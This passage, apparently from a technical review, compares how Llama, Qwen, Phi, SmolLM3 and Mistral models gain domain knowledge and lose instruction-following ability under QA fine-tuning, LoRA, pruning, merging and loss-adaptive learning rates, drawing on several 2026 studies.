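
SDFT here seems to be the 2024 offline form of self-distillation, since each model trained on a fixed file of QA data made for that model. It beat ordinary QA pairs on domain accuracy in every family and on IFEval in every family except Phi. For Llama, it also achieved higher domain accuracy than the staged method and came within two points of it on IFEval, without a document stage or a merge.

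With LoRA, Qwen and SmolLM3 learned essentially nothing and still lost 17 and 11 points on IFEval. This is a weak test of LoRA because Kou and colleagues used the same learning rate as for full fine-tuning, and LoRA usually needs a higher one.

The pruning method FAPM scores every weight change from training, keeps the top 10% and resets the rest to their original values. In Llama, it restored nearly all the instruction following but removed more than half of the domain gain. The results were much better for Qwen. After training on documents and QA pairs, the pruned model scored 9.8 points above the original on domain questions and only 2.2 below it on IFEval, and it beat the QA-trained model on every test. On CCI, however, pruned Qwen models scored about the same as the original or slightly lower on domain questions.

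The selection rule mostly chose merges that used TIES and kept the largest 30% of the changes. With only one set of changes to combine, TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve, so it works much like pruning but keeps more of the changes. For Qwen on Common Corpus, one setting gave 44.1% domain accuracy and 82.6% on IFEval, and the other gave 50.5% and 59.8%. A setting in between might suit many developers better, but the experiments didn't include one.

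Phi behaved differently from the other three. On CCI, pruning its QA-trained version returned domain accuracy to the original 27.3%, but IFEval stayed at 53.6%, almost 24 points below the original. The changes left after pruning therefore still impaired instruction following but no longer improved domain accuracy. Phi's LoRA version gained five points of domain accuracy and lost seven on IFEval, so the model can learn with less harm. It is unknown why full training harms Phi in this way.

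### Different tests, different rankings

How the families rank on forgetting also depends on the test. After QA training on Common Corpus, Phi's MMLU score fell by 10 points, compared with 37 for SmolLM3, 40 for Llama and 57 for Qwen. On IFEval, however, Phi lost more than Llama did.

Much of the MMLU loss probably comes from failure to give a readable answer letter, since some scores were below chance. Phi apparently still gave readable letters but became worse at following other instructions. Developers whose software expects a single letter would therefore choose a different model than developers who need answers to stay within word limits.

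Training on longer answers seems to reduce the loss of instruction following, but it doesn't prevent it. Shi and colleagues trained Phi, Qwen and SmolLM3 on answers of about 30 tokens, and the three models lost 45 IFEval points on average. Kou and colleagues trained the same three on paragraph-length answers, and the average loss was 35 points, even though they used three passes instead of one and a learning rate five times as high. SmolLM3 lost the most in both studies.

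### What the model already knew

Qwen started with the highest domain accuracy on both collections and gained the least, which suggests that it simply had less left to learn. To allow for this, divide each gain by the share of questions the original model got wrong:

$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{100-\text{accuracy before}}.$$

On Common Corpus, QA training closed 27% of the gap for Llama, 20% for SmolLM3, 13% for Phi and 12% for Qwen. On CCI, it closed 34%, 28%, 18% and 15%, respectively. Measuring gains as a share of the gap puts Qwen close to Phi, but both still learned about half as much as Llama. Llama, Phi and SmolLM3 began 14 to 19 points higher on CCI than on Common Corpus but gained about the same number of points on both, so a higher starting score did not hold them back. Prior knowledge limits the gain when a model already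 answers most of the questions correctly, as Qwen did on CCI, but it explains little of the difference between the other families.

Kou and colleagues investigated why Qwen knew so much about CCI. They split 507 of the source documents near the middle and measured how well each original model predicted the second half from the first. Models divide text into tokens differently, so an average per token would be unfair. They used bits per byte instead:

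$$\text{BPB}=-\frac{1}{B\ln 2}\sum_t \ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $B$ is the number of bytes in the second half, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it. A lower value means better prediction.

| Original model | Bits per byte | Accuracy on CCI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.744 | 70.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.838 | 34.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.968 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.021 | 29.2 |

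Qwen predicted the text best, which fits its high starting score. It may have been trained on similar documents, or it may just be better at Chinese, and the measurement can't distinguish between these explanations. Text prediction explains only part of the difference in accuracy. SmolLM3 is closer to Qwen than to Llama in bits per byte, but its accuracy is far closer to Llama's.

### Larger models

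Kou and colleagues repeated the Common Corpus experiment with three larger Qwen3 models. Comparing models of different sizes within one family avoids many of the differences between makers.

| Model | Domain, original | Domain, QA only | Domain, staged | IFEval, original | IFEval, QA only | IFEval, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3 | 42.4 | 50.5 | 84.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.7 | 56.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 62.2 |
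| Qwen3-14B | 40.4 | 54.8 | 59.6 | 90.0 | 62.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.2 | 56.4 | 62.8 | 87.5 | 58.5 | 67.0 |

QA training lowered IFEval scores by 27 to 34 points at every model size. The 32B model's loss was less than five points smaller than the 4B model's, and it was larger than the 14B model's. The larger models gained at least as much domain knowledge as the smallest, although they started with more. Some developers may find it more useful to compare against models without QA training. The original 32B model answered more domain questions correctly than the QA-trained 4B model, with no loss in instruction following.

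The researchers no longer have the training settings for the three larger models. If the learning rate or batch size differed between models, that could hide an effect of model size or create a false one.

Other evidence on size is mixed. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forgot slightly less after continued pretraining on code or mathematics, and less after instruction tuning. They also found that merging didn't reliably reduce forgetting, whereas Kou and colleagues' merged models scored higher on IFEval than their QA-trained models in every case. The two studies measured different abilities, since Harmon and colleagues tested knowledge and reasoning, and a model could do well on those tests and still fail to follow word limits.

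In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 4 billion to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model on 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical and half general, and ran a suite based on 28 benchmarks three times per model. Patterns of forgetting differed between families and had no consistent relation to model size. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's IFEval score rose by 0.7%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

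The 80-billion-parameter model in *CapTrack* kept its IFEval score, while the 32-billion-parameter model lost 29 points after QA training by Kou and colleagues. The training data probably matters more than the model size. Half of the *CapTrack* examples were general, which works as replay, whereas the QA training contained only domain questions.

### Learning rate as a hidden cause

Kou and colleagues trained all four small models in their experiments at a learning rate of 0.00005. If that rate was about right for Llama but too high for SmolLM3, SmolLM3 would look fragile in the comparison even though a lower rate might have prevented the damage.

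Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how gains and losses vary across model families in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B on TOFU, a dataset of QA pairs about 200 invented authors, so neither model could have learned the facts beforehand. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the invented authors. The other two are changes in IFEval and MMLU scores, in points.

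| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 / 0 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 / 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.5 / −9.4 / −19.6 | 83.3 / −21.7 / −3.6 |
| Fine-tuning at a low rate | 65.8 / +3.1 / −3.2 | 69.5 / −6.2 / +0.9 |
| LoRA | 82.3 / −9.1 / −9.2 | 82.0 / −15.7 / −3.8 |
| Loss-adaptive rate | 83.3 / +0.5 / −0.8 | 84.3 / 0.0 / −2.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama and Qwen learned equally well, but Llama lost more than twice as much on IFEval. This reverses the order in Kou and colleagues' experiments, where Llama lost least. The experiments used different data and Llama models of different sizes and generations, but a ranking that reverses under such changes is a poor guide to choosing a model family.

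The loss-adaptive schedule, called FINCH, sets the learning rate at each step $i$ to

$$\eta_i=\min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i+\varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right).$$

Here $\bar L_i$ is a running average of the loss on recent batches, $\eta_{\text{base}}$ sets the overall scale, $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\max}$ caps the rate. When the average loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the rate can rise fourfold. Training therefore starts slowly, while the model still predicts the new names poorly, and speeds up as it learns them.

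The reasoning behind the schedule has three steps. One training step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. Under mild assumptions about the network, the gradient is never larger than a constant times the square root of the loss $L_i$ on the current batch. The increase in loss on old tasks from that step is therefore at most

$$C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i}+C_2\,\eta_i^2L_i,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Dividing the rate by the square root of the loss keeps this limit roughly level throughout training. It is only an upper limit, so actual forgetting could be far smaller and follow another pattern. The results in the table are better support for the method than the proof.

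With the new schedule, the drop in IFEval scores disappeared in both families, and the models learned as much as before. A uniformly low learning rate also preserved instruction following, but the models learned only about half as much. The apparent difference between Llama and Qwen therefore came largely from how fast each model trained while its training loss was high. Nobody has tried the schedule on paragraph-length answers from real documents, or on Phi and SmolLM3.

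Prashant and colleagues found that interpolating the fine-tuned weights back towards the original ones left IFEval scores 38 points below their starting level for Qwen and 50 for Llama, far worse than fine-tuning alone. This is hard to reconcile with the success of merging elsewhere. They chose each method's settings only by accuracy on the new task, which would favour heavy training and little interpolation. Choosing settings by general tests as well, as Kou and colleagues did, should avoid the worst of these losses.

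### Mistral and Qwen on German medicine

The comparisons so far don't include Mistral models. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained two Mistral models and one Qwen model on 5.1 billion words of German medical text, which came from the web rather than a generator. They started from instruct models, made two passes through the text, and used SLERP to merge each trained model with its original. The table shows average accuracy on four German medical tests and accuracy on a German version of the GSM8K mathematics problems.

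| Model | Medical, original | Medical, trained | Medical, merged | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, trained | GSM8K, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 56.9 |

The 24B model, the strongest, gained least from training and was the only one to lose mathematical ability. Its 1.6-point medical gain before merging is within the margin of error. In head-to-head comparisons of medical answers, a judge model also rated the original above its merged version, whereas the merged Qwen beat its original about two to one.

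Some of the improvement came from practice in German, or simply from more good text, rather than from medical knowledge. In a control run, Doll and colleagues trained Qwen on the same amount of unfiltered German web text, less than 1% of which was medical. Its medical score rose by 2.6 points, nearly half of the 5.8 points gained from the medical collection. A model that started out weaker in German could therefore gain more from the same documents without learning more medicine.

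The study didn't include IFEval, but GPT-4.1 checked the answers to 216 medical questions for faults. The merged Mistral-7B switched languages unexpectedly in 207 of its answers, compared with 12 for the original. Qwen showed no such rise. The number of answers with spelling mistakes rose from 85 to 125 for Mistral-7B and fell from 118 to 41 for Qwen. The 24B Mistral model hardly changed on any of these faults, so the language switching isn't common to the whole Mistral family. Mistral-7B is older and has a much smaller vocabulary, and either could be the reason.

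### Facts that training leaves out

A model's average accuracy can rise even when it fails to learn some of its training examples. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that Qwen, Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models had failed to learn. After training had converged, they turned each training example into a multiple-choice question and asked the model that question five times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model never chose the right option.

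Across ten datasets, 15.3% of the examples remained unlearned on average. The true share may be higher, because the test counts an example as learned if the model answers correctly at least once in five attempts. With four options, a model that guesses independently each time would do this about 76% of the time.

Xue and colleagues identified five causes:

- The model lacks background knowledge that the example depends on.
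- The example contradicts something the model learned in pretraining.
- Examples in the training data contradict one another.
- Later examples overwrite earlier ones.
- Training is too short for rare or complicated examples.

One experiment tested the first cause on medical questions whose background the base model seemed to lack. Increasing fine-tuning from two passes to ten raised the share of questions the model learned from 65.3% to only 66.8%. Continued pretraining on background documents about the missing subjects, followed by the same fine-tuning, raised it to 82.1%. The documents added training as well as background, but extra training alone had done little in the ten-pass run.

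Conflicts between the data and a model's existing beliefs were similarly common across the model families compared. Before any remedy, 12.3% of examples from a science dataset contradicted a confident belief of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 13.1% contradicted one of Llama 2 7B. Continued pretraining reduced both figures by about 3.5 percentage points. The larger model in each family had slightly fewer conflicts.

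Because OLMo 2 7B's pretraining data is public, Xue and colleagues could check the training examples against it. They judged that 19.3% of the examples had no counterpart in the relevant pretraining text and that 14.5% contradicted it. Continued pretraining on the missing material lowered the model's scores on all six broad tests. The falls were largest where the most knowledge had been missing, at 8.1% on a multilingual exam and 6.8% on graduate-level science questions, and smallest on reasoning, at 1.2%. Scores seem to fall more when the added knowledge is further from what the model already has. But the paper gives no matching scores for Qwen or Llama, so the falls can't be attributed to the OLMo family in particular, and it includes no test of instruction following.

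### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the form of the data, the training stage and the model family together. Kou and colleagues came closest, comparing QA pairs with documents in four model families. Llama was the only family in which they started raw-document training from both the base and the instruct version, and they did not follow the base-model runs with general instruction tuning. Their data also didn't include separate fact statements, the form that did best in *Knowledge-Instruct*.

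It is hard to tell a trait of a model family from a poor match between one model and one recipe without a study that tests several families on the same recipes. Bashir and colleagues' standard QA pairs on German law, for example, lowered Llama's scores on open questions and raised Gemma's, and better questions then helped both. A full experiment with three forms of data, two stages, four families and three repeats would take 72 training runs. A well-funded laboratory could afford this with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, but it would also need to tune the learning rate for each model. Otherwise the results, like those of existing comparisons, could not separate family traits from poor matches between model and recipe.
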